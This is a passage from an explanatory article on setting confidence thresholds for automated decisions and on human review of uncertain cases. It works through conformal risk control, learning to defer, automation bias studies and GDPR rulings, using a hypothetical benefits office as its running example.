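If the office already knew the outcome of the next claim, it could choose the loosest threshold that kept the average loss over all 500 claims, including that one, within 5%. The next claim is equally likely to be any of the 500, so its expected loss would be at most 5%. The office doesn't know the outcome, so the rule includes the term B/(n+1) to cover the worst possible one. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss stays within 5%.

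The rule is stricter when there are fewer calibration claims. With fewer than 19, it refers every claim. With 19, it allows no mistakes, and with 4,999 it allows 249, or 4.98%.

### Wrong decisions among all cases and among decided cases

The office tries five thresholds on its calibration claims:

| Threshold | Claims decided | Wrong decisions | Wrong, as a share of all 499 claims | Wrong, as a share of decided claims |
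|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 499 | 75 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.70 | 430 | 45 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.80 | 380 | 24 | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 18 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.95 | 120 | 10 | 2.0% | 8.3% |

A stricter gate can turn a wrong decision into a referral but can't create a new mistake, so tightening the gate never raises the share of all claims that the software decides wrongly. Conformal risk control therefore applies, and the office sets its threshold at 0.80.

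The selective risk, shown in the last column, falls at first and then rises, because the scores between 0.80 and 0.95 form one of Doku's inversion zones. The rule gives no protection here. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise as well as fall, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the user sets.

A limit on wrong decisions as a share of all claims can also mislead when the gate lets the software decide very few of them. If the software decided only 5% of claims, it could get every one wrong and still meet a 5% limit. Someone whose benefit the software has suspended has more reason to care about the error rate among the claims it decided.

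### Limiting errors among decided cases

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. Each test assumes that a threshold is unsafe, and the user accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that assumption implausible. The user chooses an error limit α and a small probability δ that the accepted threshold breaks it.

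Suppose the office wants at most 10% of automated decisions to be wrong (α = 0.10) and accepts a 10% chance of exceeding that limit (δ = 0.10). At a threshold of 0.80, the software made 24 mistakes in 380 decisions. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 24 or fewer mistakes would be about 0.8%. The same calculation gives 8% at a threshold of 0.90, 34% at 0.95, 66% at 0.70 and nearly 100% at 0.50. Each of the five tests could approve a bad threshold by chance, so the office divides δ by five and accepts only thresholds where the result is 2% or less, which leaves only 0.80.

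Dividing δ among hundreds of thresholds makes each test harder to pass. The office can instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full 10%, and stop at the first failure. It must choose the order without looking at the calibration data, and a bad order can stop the testing before it reaches a threshold that would pass. If the office started with the strictest threshold, 0.95, that test would fail and it would have to refer every claim. If earlier data had led it to start at 0.80, that threshold would pass and 0.70 would fail.

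Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, had already given a guarantee of this kind. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the range of candidate thresholds, so 5,000 calibration cases need only 13 tests. Each test calculates an upper bound on the error rate among decided cases, using 1/13 of δ. They tried it on CIFAR-10, a 10-category counterpart of CIFAR-100, with a network that was wrong on 6.5% of images. With δ = 0.001, they got these results on images that they had kept out of the calibration:

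| Error limit | Coverage | Error rate among decided images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

They warn that the bound can be far from the limit if the confidence scores rank cases badly. Users therefore have to check both the limit they entered and the bound the algorithm reports.

Guarantees that hold with high probability leave more cases undecided, so two 2026 papers look for a guarantee on the average loss that leaves fewer. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a threshold rule nearly keeps its limit if removing one calibration case barely changes the loss. The user can correct for this change by subtracting it from α before setting the threshold. He tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among decided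 images. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with a correction of 0.6 percentage points. Learn then Test was much more cautious, and its results varied more between samples. He estimated the correction by resampling the calibration data, but has not proved that this estimate is reliable.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a running total that adds 1 − α for every wrong decision and subtracts α for every correct one. The total is zero or less exactly when the error rate among decided cases is at most α. An earlier method chose the loosest threshold at which the total on the calibration data was −1 or lower. The paper constructs an example in which this method exceeds its error limit, even though the cases are independent draws from one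 population. The total moves up and down as the threshold loosens, so the search can stop at a threshold where the total is low only by chance.

Their repair starts with an anchor, a threshold already shown to be safe on separate data, and loosens it by only a limited number of cases. Suppose the anchor accepts half of all claims with a 6% error rate, and the limit is 10%. By one of their formulas, an office could loosen the threshold by at most 7 claims if it had 499 calibration claims, or 111 if it had 4,999. Their experiments also showed little room to loosen the threshold when the anchor's safety margin was small.

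### Averages, groups and individuals

Conformal risk control guarantees the error limit only on average over possible calibration samples and future cases, but an office has only one calibration sample. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, more than four in ten splits exceeded the limit, though some of the variation between splits comes from chance in the test images. An office that can't accept those odds needs a guarantee with a δ.

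An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. If the software wrongly decides 3% of claims from 90% of claimants and 23% from the other 10%, the overall rate is 5%. The usual remedy is group-wise calibration, in which the office applies the rule separately to each group's claims. It can then give each group its own threshold or use the strictest one for everybody. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies group-wise limits to language models.

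Group-wise calibration requires the office to record who belongs to which group and to have enough labelled cases from each. If only 50 calibration claims came from the smaller group, a 5% limit would allow one mistake among them, or 2%, so the office would probably refer more of that group's claims. Overlapping groups make this harder. Angelopoulos adjusted scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, so that they were right on average for three racial groups and both sexes at once. This corrects bias in the scores, but it doesn't limit the share of wrong decisions in each group.

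None of these methods guarantees an error limit for an individual. The limit applies to the office's decisions overall, and one claimant's chance of a wrong decision may be much higher or lower. To calibrate a 5% limit for her alone, the office would need at least 19 past claims exchangeable with hers, and each additional detail it matches on leaves fewer such claims.

### When the cases change

Drift breaks exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a limit on the damage:

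expected loss ≤ α + B × Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁)

The sum runs over the calibration cases. TV is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the distribution behind each calibration case differs from the one behind the new case. If this distance were only 0.001 for each of the office's 499 claims, the limit would rise from 5% to about 55%. The true error rate might be far lower, but the guarantee would no longer be useful to the office.

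If only the mix of claimants changes, the office can give more weight to calibration claims that resemble the new ones. This preserves the guarantee as long as a claim with a given record is as likely to be ineligible as it was before. New benefit rules could change that likelihood.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the data by adjusting a working limit, αₜ, after every case:

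αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working limit by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss. If the working limit starts at 0.05, the miss rate is certain to be within 19 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases, and within 1.9 points after 10,000. A larger γ makes the limit adapt faster but also makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

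Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to predict daily swings in share prices, with a target of 90%. A fixed method fell well short of that target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to it. Their main comparison used four stocks on which the fixed method had clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive method worked on all 12 stocks they examined.

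*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker because it holds only on average over the whole stream of cases. A system could make most of its mistakes in one month and still meet the target over several years. The method also requires the correct answer soon after each prediction. Share prices are public the next day, but a benefits office would have to audit a random sample of its automated decisions to find out which were wrong.

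*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested an adaptive gate on language models. When the data changed gradually, the gate reduced violations of the error limit from 60% to 4%. When a gate was calibrated on one dataset and used on another, both the fixed and adaptive versions exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. This second result is hard to interpret because the printed formula lowers the threshold after a mistake, which would let more answers through. Either the formula has a sign error or the gate was adjusting in the wrong direction. The formula also tracks mistakes as a share of all questions, whereas the limit applies only to answered ones.

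### Putting severity into the loss

To limit harm rather than the number of mistakes, the office can weight each mistake by its own loss values, 20 units for a wrongful suspension and 5 for a wrongful payment, which makes B = 20. If it limits the average loss to 0.5 units per claim, the total loss on 499 calibration claims can be at most 230 units. Suppose the 24 mistakes at the 0.80 threshold are 8 wrongful suspensions and 16 wrongful payments. Their total loss is 240 units, which exceeds the limit, so the office can't use that threshold. If the 18 mistakes at 0.90 are 6 wrongful suspensions and 12 wrongful payments, their total loss is 180 units, and the office can use that threshold.

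The office can't add the 1-unit cost of a review to this loss, because a stricter gate would then raise the loss on some claims from 0 to 1. The rule requires that a stricter gate never raise the loss. The office therefore has to limit harm and minimize total cost in separate calculations.

The rule requires far more data when rare errors can be disastrous. If one wrongful suspension could cause a loss of 1,000 units, the office would need at least 1,999 calibration claims before the software could decide any claims under the rule, even if it had made no mistakes on the calibration claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to limit the chance that a loss exceeds a chosen size. This requires less data but doesn't account for how far the loss could exceed that size.

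### Guarantees for language models

A guarantee can require so many referrals that the system is hardly worth using. Kotte gives the minimum. If a model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the limit among decided cases is α, any gate must refer at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them, because even a perfect gate can only remove wrong answers. For the office's second model, with μ = 0.15 and α = 0.10, the minimum is 5.6%. Its real gate refers 24%.

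Kotte calculated the minimum share of answers that open language models would have to withhold when extracting names from news text, again with a 10% error limit. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24% and would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, compared with 42% and at least 35.6% for a model with 3 billion. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict error limit, the most powerful of three tests found an acceptable threshold in 80. A more accurate model would lower the minimum, so the calculation is worth repeating whenever an organization changes models.

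*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that, instead of withholding a whole answer, removes individual claims until what remains is factual with a guaranteed probability. By contrast, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but does not claim a conformal guarantee, for example under drift.

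In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to whole systems of AI agents and human reviewers. They choose the review policy that needs the least staff time on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on new cases to see whether it meets a reliability target. Two models with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of staff time to meet the same target. In a trial with 750 questions about patient records, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% without help and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to reach 76%, staff had to check 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

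All these guarantees depend on the labels. The office counts a decision as wrong when it differs from a caseworker's finding, so a 5% error limit is a limit on disagreement with caseworkers. If caseworkers wrongly reject a certain kind of claim, a model that does the same will pass the test.

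## Human review of uncertain cases

When a gate holds back a claim, a caseworker has to decide it. The earlier calculations assumed perfect caseworkers, but real ones make mistakes and have limited time, and the model's suggestion can sway them. Whether a referral reduces harm therefore depends on the caseworker as well as the model.

### Learning to defer

The textbook version of Chow's rule assigns every referral the same penalty, regardless of who handles it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates why this is a problem, using the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so an ordinary gate would send possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

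Their alternative, learning to defer, takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. The system sends a case to a person when the person's expected loss plus the cost of review is lower than the model's expected loss. In simplified form, training looks for the smallest value of

Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (reviewer's loss + cost of review)]

The sum runs over past cases, and s is 1 if a case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides it. Madras and colleagues show that this amounts to an ordinary reject option if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

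Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes count equally and review is free. The system should refer a case if

max_y P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The left side is the probability that the model's preferred answer is correct, and the right side is the probability that the reviewer's answer, M, is correct. If a review has a cost c(x), the office subtracts it from the right side. For example, if the model is 70% sure that a claimant is eligible and caseworkers are right on 90% of similar claims, the office should refer the claim to a caseworker unless a review costs more than a fifth as much as a mistake.

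An office could estimate the two probabilities with separate models and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag instead train one model that treats "defer" as an extra label. For a past case with true answer y and reviewer's answer m, the training penalty is

−log q(y) − 1[m = y] × log q(defer)

where q is the softmax output for each label and 1[m = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards deferral only on cases that the reviewer got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs for the claim above would be 0.37 for "eligible", 0.16 for "ineligible" and 0.47 for "defer", so the system would refer it.

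Training everything together also lets a simple model specialize. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, the model can separate the answers only with a straight line, and a reviewer is always right about one group of cases. Training the model alone produces a line that fits neither that group nor the other, but when the model is trained with the reviewer, she can handle the first group and the line can be fitted to the second.

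These methods need past cases with both the reviewer's answer and the truth. The benefits office has only its caseworkers' findings, so it would have to reinvestigate a sample of claims more thoroughly or use successful appeals. The published tests avoided this problem by relying heavily on simulated reviewers. Madras and colleagues simulated one who was accurate but ignored fairness, one who was strongly biased and one who was inconsistent. They found that deferral could make the whole system more accurate and fairer, partly because the model can decide cases itself when they involve a group the reviewer treats badly. But simulated reviewers don't tire or start to copy the model, as real ones can.

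### What a fallible reviewer costs

Suppose that the benefits office's caseworkers wrongly suspend 10% of the eligible claimants they review and wrongly pay 10% of the ineligible ones. With the office's invented losses, a review of a claim with score p now costs

1 + 0.10 × [5p + 20(1 − p)] = 3 − 1.5p

Reviewing costs less than paying when 3 − 1.5p < 5p, or p > 0.46. It costs less than suspending when 3 − 1.5p < 20(1 − p), or p < 0.92. The range of scores worth reviewing therefore shrinks from 0.20–0.95 to about 0.46–0.92. If caseworkers were wrong on more than 37.5% of each kind of claim, review would not be worthwhile at any score.

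The next table shows the cost of the example month under different policies. The last column is for caseworkers who always follow the machine's recommendation, which is suspension above 0.80 and payment below it.

| Policy | No mistakes | 10% mistakes | Copies the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| No review, single cut-off of 0.80 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Review all 725 flagged claims | 1,025 | 2,115 | 1,825 |
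| Review scores of 0.20–0.95 | 805 | 1,166 | 1,395 |
| Review scores of 0.46–0.92 | 1,030 | 1,076 | 1,170 |

With perfect caseworkers, Chow's rule saved 295 units compared with no review. If caseworkers make errors 10% of the time, review can save at most about 25 units, and only if the office narrows the review range. Keeping the old range would be worse than no review. Sending every flagged claim to a caseworker would be worse than ignoring the model, because most flagged claimants are eligible and about 49 of them would wrongly lose their benefit.

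A caseworker who always copies the machine's prediction adds 1 unit per review and prevents no harm. The month's records would still list her claims as checked by a person.

The office's figures overstate how quickly review stops being worthwhile, because a wrongful suspension is so harmful in this example. A caseworker who favoured payment when in doubt would do better than one who erred equally in both directions. The calculation also omits the value that claimants may place on having a person hear their case.

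Chatrath and colleagues include the reviewer's success rate in their READY framework. For a system that either accepts an agent's result or sends it to a person, the reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

Here c is the coverage, a is the share of accepted results that are right, and a_h is the share of referred cases that the reviewers get right. The benefits office's second model decided 380 of 499 claims at its 0.80 threshold and got 356 right, leaving 119 for caseworkers. If the caseworkers get 90% of those right, the whole system is right on 92.8% of claims. If they only copy the model, which was right on 68 of the 119, the system is right on 85%, the same as with no review.

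READY also calculates the lowest a_h at which a policy still meets its target. For the office to reach 92%, caseworkers would have to be right on about 87% of the referred claims. READY applies a stricter test, which requires a lower confidence bound on new cases to meet the target. An office should measure a_h on referred claims, because these tend to be harder than average and a stricter gate changes which claims are referred. Chatrath and colleagues let users assume a value instead, and their comparison of GPT-5.4 with Sonnet 5 depends on assumptions about how well reviewers perform.

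### Ranking cases when reviewers are scarce

If the office has more claims than its staff can review, it has to choose among them. It can rank them by uncertainty, with scores closest to 0.5 at the top. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that this ranking is right when scores are calibrated, all mistakes count equally and reviewers are perfect. Under those conditions, reviewing a claim with score p prevents an expected min(p, 1 − p) mistakes, which is largest at 0.5.

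In the benefits office, neither the costs nor the caseworkers meet those conditions. Suppose the office has time for 70 reviews. Claims with scores of 0.40 are more uncertain than those with scores of 0.90, so if the office ranked claims by uncertainty, it would spend all 70 reviews on them. But paying such a claim costs an expected 2.00 units and reviewing it costs 2.40, so these reviews would raise the month's cost by 28 units. At 0.90, suspending a claim costs 2.00 units and reviewing it costs 1.65, so 70 reviews would save about 25 units. The office should therefore rank claims by the gain from review, which is the expected cost without a review minus the expected cost with one, including the reviewer's time.

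In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. They ranked each photograph by the doctors' estimated error minus the algorithm's, and gave the algorithm those with the largest difference. The error rate was roughly 5.5% when doctors examined every photograph and 4% when the algorithm did. Splitting the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

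Part of the gain came from differences in difficulty between photographs. The algorithm made no errors on around 40% of them and far more errors than average on a small group. Automating the easy photographs also freed doctors' time, so several doctors could look at each of the others. Raghu and colleagues point out that even a planner who considers an algorithm's mistakes much worse than a doctor's could safely automate the photographs on which the algorithm makes no mistakes.

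For answers written by language models, the gain also depends on whether a reviewer can correct the mistake. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

(probability of being wrong × ease of correction × severity) ÷ cost of review

Researchers built a test of 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the researchers' formula both selected almost entirely wrong answers. The available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by the formula.

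The formula favours errors that are easy to correct, such as wrong numbers, but the test rates these as less severe than, for example, a wrong conclusion. As a result, the formula left more severity-weighted error unreviewed than ranking by risk did. In one detailed run, it also left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. No people took part in the test, and the researchers set the values for ease and severity themselves. Their method also gives a reviewer no credit for withholding an answer that she can't correct, though that would protect the user too.

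Capacity also affects how long claims are delayed, because each new claim waits for those ahead of it. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, a team that can finish 10 reviews a day takes an average of 1/(10 − λ) days to return a claim, where λ is the average number arriving each day. The average is one day at 9 arrivals a day and ten days at 9.9.

Suppose the office holds payments during reviews and each day of delay costs 0.2 units. A ten-day delay would add 2 units to the cost of every review, and only cases scoring between about 0.77 and 0.81 would be worth sending. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of a referral as changing with the state of the queue. It builds on work by Lykouris and Weng, who combine decisions about which cases to admit for review with decisions about scheduling them. In their setting, as in the benefits office,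 the system learns the right answer only after a review is complete, so a backlog also delays its training data.

Tired reviewers may be less accurate as well as slower. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that counts the cases a person has handled and uses that number, along with the new case, to decide whether to refer it. Because each referral raises the count, the system can account for the possibility that a referral now will make later reviews less reliable. An office would first have to measure how its caseworkers' accuracy changes over a day.

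### The argument that a human check makes a system safe

Organizations often defend an automated system by saying that a human checks its decisions. That check can prevent harm only if the wrong decisions reach the reviewer, and if the reviewer has information the model lacks, enough time to use it and the authority to disagree. The reviewer must also be right when the model is wrong. Experiments provide evidence on each of these conditions, though most were in medicine.

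Many wrong decisions can bypass a reviewer, as the benefits office's gate shows. Without review, the single cut-off of 0.80 produces 196 mistakes in the month. A gate that refers scores of 0.20–0.95 sends 97 of them to caseworkers, and the other 99 go through. The narrower range suited to fallible caseworkers sends only 7, all of them among the 8 wrongful suspensions. The gate therefore does select the most harmful mistakes, but telling claimants that a person had checked the machine's errors would be misleading.

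A gate is also likely to miss mistakes on unfamiliar cases, such as the freelance translator whose overdue payment gave her a score of almost exactly 1. Her case would reach a reviewer only through a check that doesn't depend on low confidence, such as a random audit or a rule that a person must approve every suspension.

### Information, time and authority

Madras and colleagues assume that the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as the results of further medical tests. A caseworker can phone the claimant or ask for a letter from her landlord, but only if there is time.

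People tend to rely on the machine when they are short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on AI in medical education, reports that users defer to the machine more often when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for confidence gates, because the claims that reach a caseworker may be the hardest to check.

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a model to score how likely a child was to be at risk, and call workers decided whether to open an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had details from the call and other records, and they could depart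 from the score. The study covered real decisions, but the faulty scores were not assigned at random, so other differences between the calls may explain part of the result.

More recent evidence from doctors is less encouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary medical resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

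Three experts who didn't know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic accuracy. It averaged 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without them, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't lower accuracy on the three cases without them, they lowered it by about 28 points on the cases that had them. Many of these physicians went wrong even though they had time, training and full authority to disagree.

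The comparison group received correct recommendations, so the trial shows the effect of bad advice compared with good advice. It doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. A model that was wrong on half its cases would also be unusually inaccurate for a deployed model.

### Do reviewers repeat the machine's mistakes?

The physicians showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias, acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the machine fails to flag. Its strength varies with the task, the interface design and whether people are accountable for the result. Overlooking unflagged problems is also a concern in the benefits office, since a caseworker may look less closely at a claim with a low score.

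*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports some of the clearest figures, from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

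| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions. According to the review, these figures may not apply to a tool in daily use, because the study measured responses to advice that supposedly came from an algorithm.

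The imperfect-reviewer calculation assumed that caseworkers err on 10% of claims whether the machine is right or wrong. Automation bias breaks that assumption. Consider claims with a score of 0.90, for which the machine recommends suspension. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly reject 10% of its correct recommendations and wrongly accept a share w of its incorrect ones. A review then costs

1 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × w × 20 = 1.45 + 2w

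Automatic suspension results in a loss of 2 units, so review is worthwhile only if w is below 27.5%. In the mammography study, radiologists' ratings were wrong 54.5% to 80.2% of the time after a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers aren't radiologists, and some of those ratings might have been wrong anyway, but the gap is wide enough that an office should measure w before relying on review.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study, people interpreting X-rays gave their own answers before seeing the AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

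On these figures, the AI's advice would help participants overall if it were right in more than about 26% of cases, or 42% for students. Averages like these can support using the tool, but a patient whose scan it gets wrong can still be harmed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without AI.

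Advice can therefore raise people's average performance even if bad advice makes them repeat particular mistakes. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

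The eye-photograph results are compatible with this finding because Raghu and colleagues gave each photograph either to the algorithm or to doctors, whereas in most experiments on automation bias, people see the machine's answer before deciding. An office that wants independent judgement can refer a claim without showing the score, although the caseworker may still guess why she received it.

### Ways to keep review independent

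DWP already withholds the rating on the low-risk requests it sends to staff. An office can go further by requiring caseworkers to record a decision before they see any score, as participants in the X-ray study did. Accuracy fell much less after wrong advice in that study than in the mammography experiment, but the two studies used different images, readers and AI output, so the order of the steps may not explain the difference.

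Recording both decisions also lets the office see how often the score changed a caseworker's mind and whether the change was right. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also gave their reasons for changing an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, the reasons were fairly evenly split between noticing something they had missed, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear causes. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An office could use such answers to identify which caseworkers return to the evidence and which merely feel reassured.

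Judging a case before seeing the machine's recommendation is slower than starting with the recommendation. It is one of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a machine's answer, a seemingly gentler alternative, don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

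Warnings may help if they appear on the right cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The trial used six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. The color depended on the average rating from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

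That result is promising but imprecise, and the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the light produced it. The light also depends on the other models detecting the first model's errors. They may detect errors that researchers planted more reliably than mistakes that all language models tend to make. A wrong green light would give the physician another reason to accept a bad recommendation.

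Researchers plant errors to measure automation bias, and an office can do the same as a routine control. It could add invented claims with wrong recommendations to each caseworker's queue and count how many she accepts. If she accepted 14 out of 50, or 28%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, so the office would need many such claims to judge one person, but fewer per person to judge a whole team. The claims have to look real, and they add to the workload. They could also make caseworkers more watchful than they would be if the machine were nearly always right, and the test would then overstate how many real mistakes they catch.

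Workload limits help give reviewers enough time to check each claim. An office could cap the number of reviews per person per day, based on the point where accuracy on planted claims starts to fall. The cap reduces capacity, so the office also has to decide what to do with claims beyond it. If it decides them automatically, those claims get no human review on the busiest days. If it holds them, it creates the delays described earlier.

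Many organizations track how often reviewers override the machine, since a rate near zero suggests that they are approving whatever they see. The rate alone can mislead. The office's 70 claims with scores of 0.90 include 7 eligible claimants, and the machine recommends suspending all 70. Four kinds of caseworker would, on average, give these results:

| Caseworker | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrongful suspensions remaining |
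|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Errs on 10% of either kind | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Overrides 7 claims at random | 7 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Copies the machine | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The perfect caseworker and the random one have the same override rate, so staff can meet a target for the rate without protecting anybody. An office therefore has to check samples of both overrides and approvals, or pair the rate with results on planted claims. The expected rate also depends on the scores, since a perfect caseworker would override only 1 in 50 claims scored 0.98.

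### When the law counts a person as involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

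A token human check doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines that EU regulators finalized in 2018 require a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A caseworker who can see only a score would probably not meet this standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor a system and step in on exceptions, and people who set its objectives and review overall results. Because Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, a manager who only reads monthly totals wouldn't meet the standard either.

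The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores, and lenders decided whether to make loans. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to refusal. An organization therefore can't avoid the rule just because an employee or another company formally takes the last step.

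After the ruling, the benefits office still has difficulty telling whether a caseworker has checked the machine's predictions. If she agrees with the machine on 98% of claims scored 0.98, she may have checked each one carefully or checked none. It would help if she recorded what she looked at and why she agreed, or if she made her decision before seeing the score.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB's) *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts after suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed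 low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had told them too little about the automated decisions.

The French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority didn't have to decide how thorough a human check must be. Uber disputes part of the finding. It said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. It has appealed, and the EDPB says there is no final court decision yet.

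*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for focusing on the system's operator. The drivers' complaints show why the person affected by the decision matters too. Even a careful reviewer may lack a fact that only the driver knows, so giving drivers a chance to respond before deactivation can supply independent information that staff training would not.

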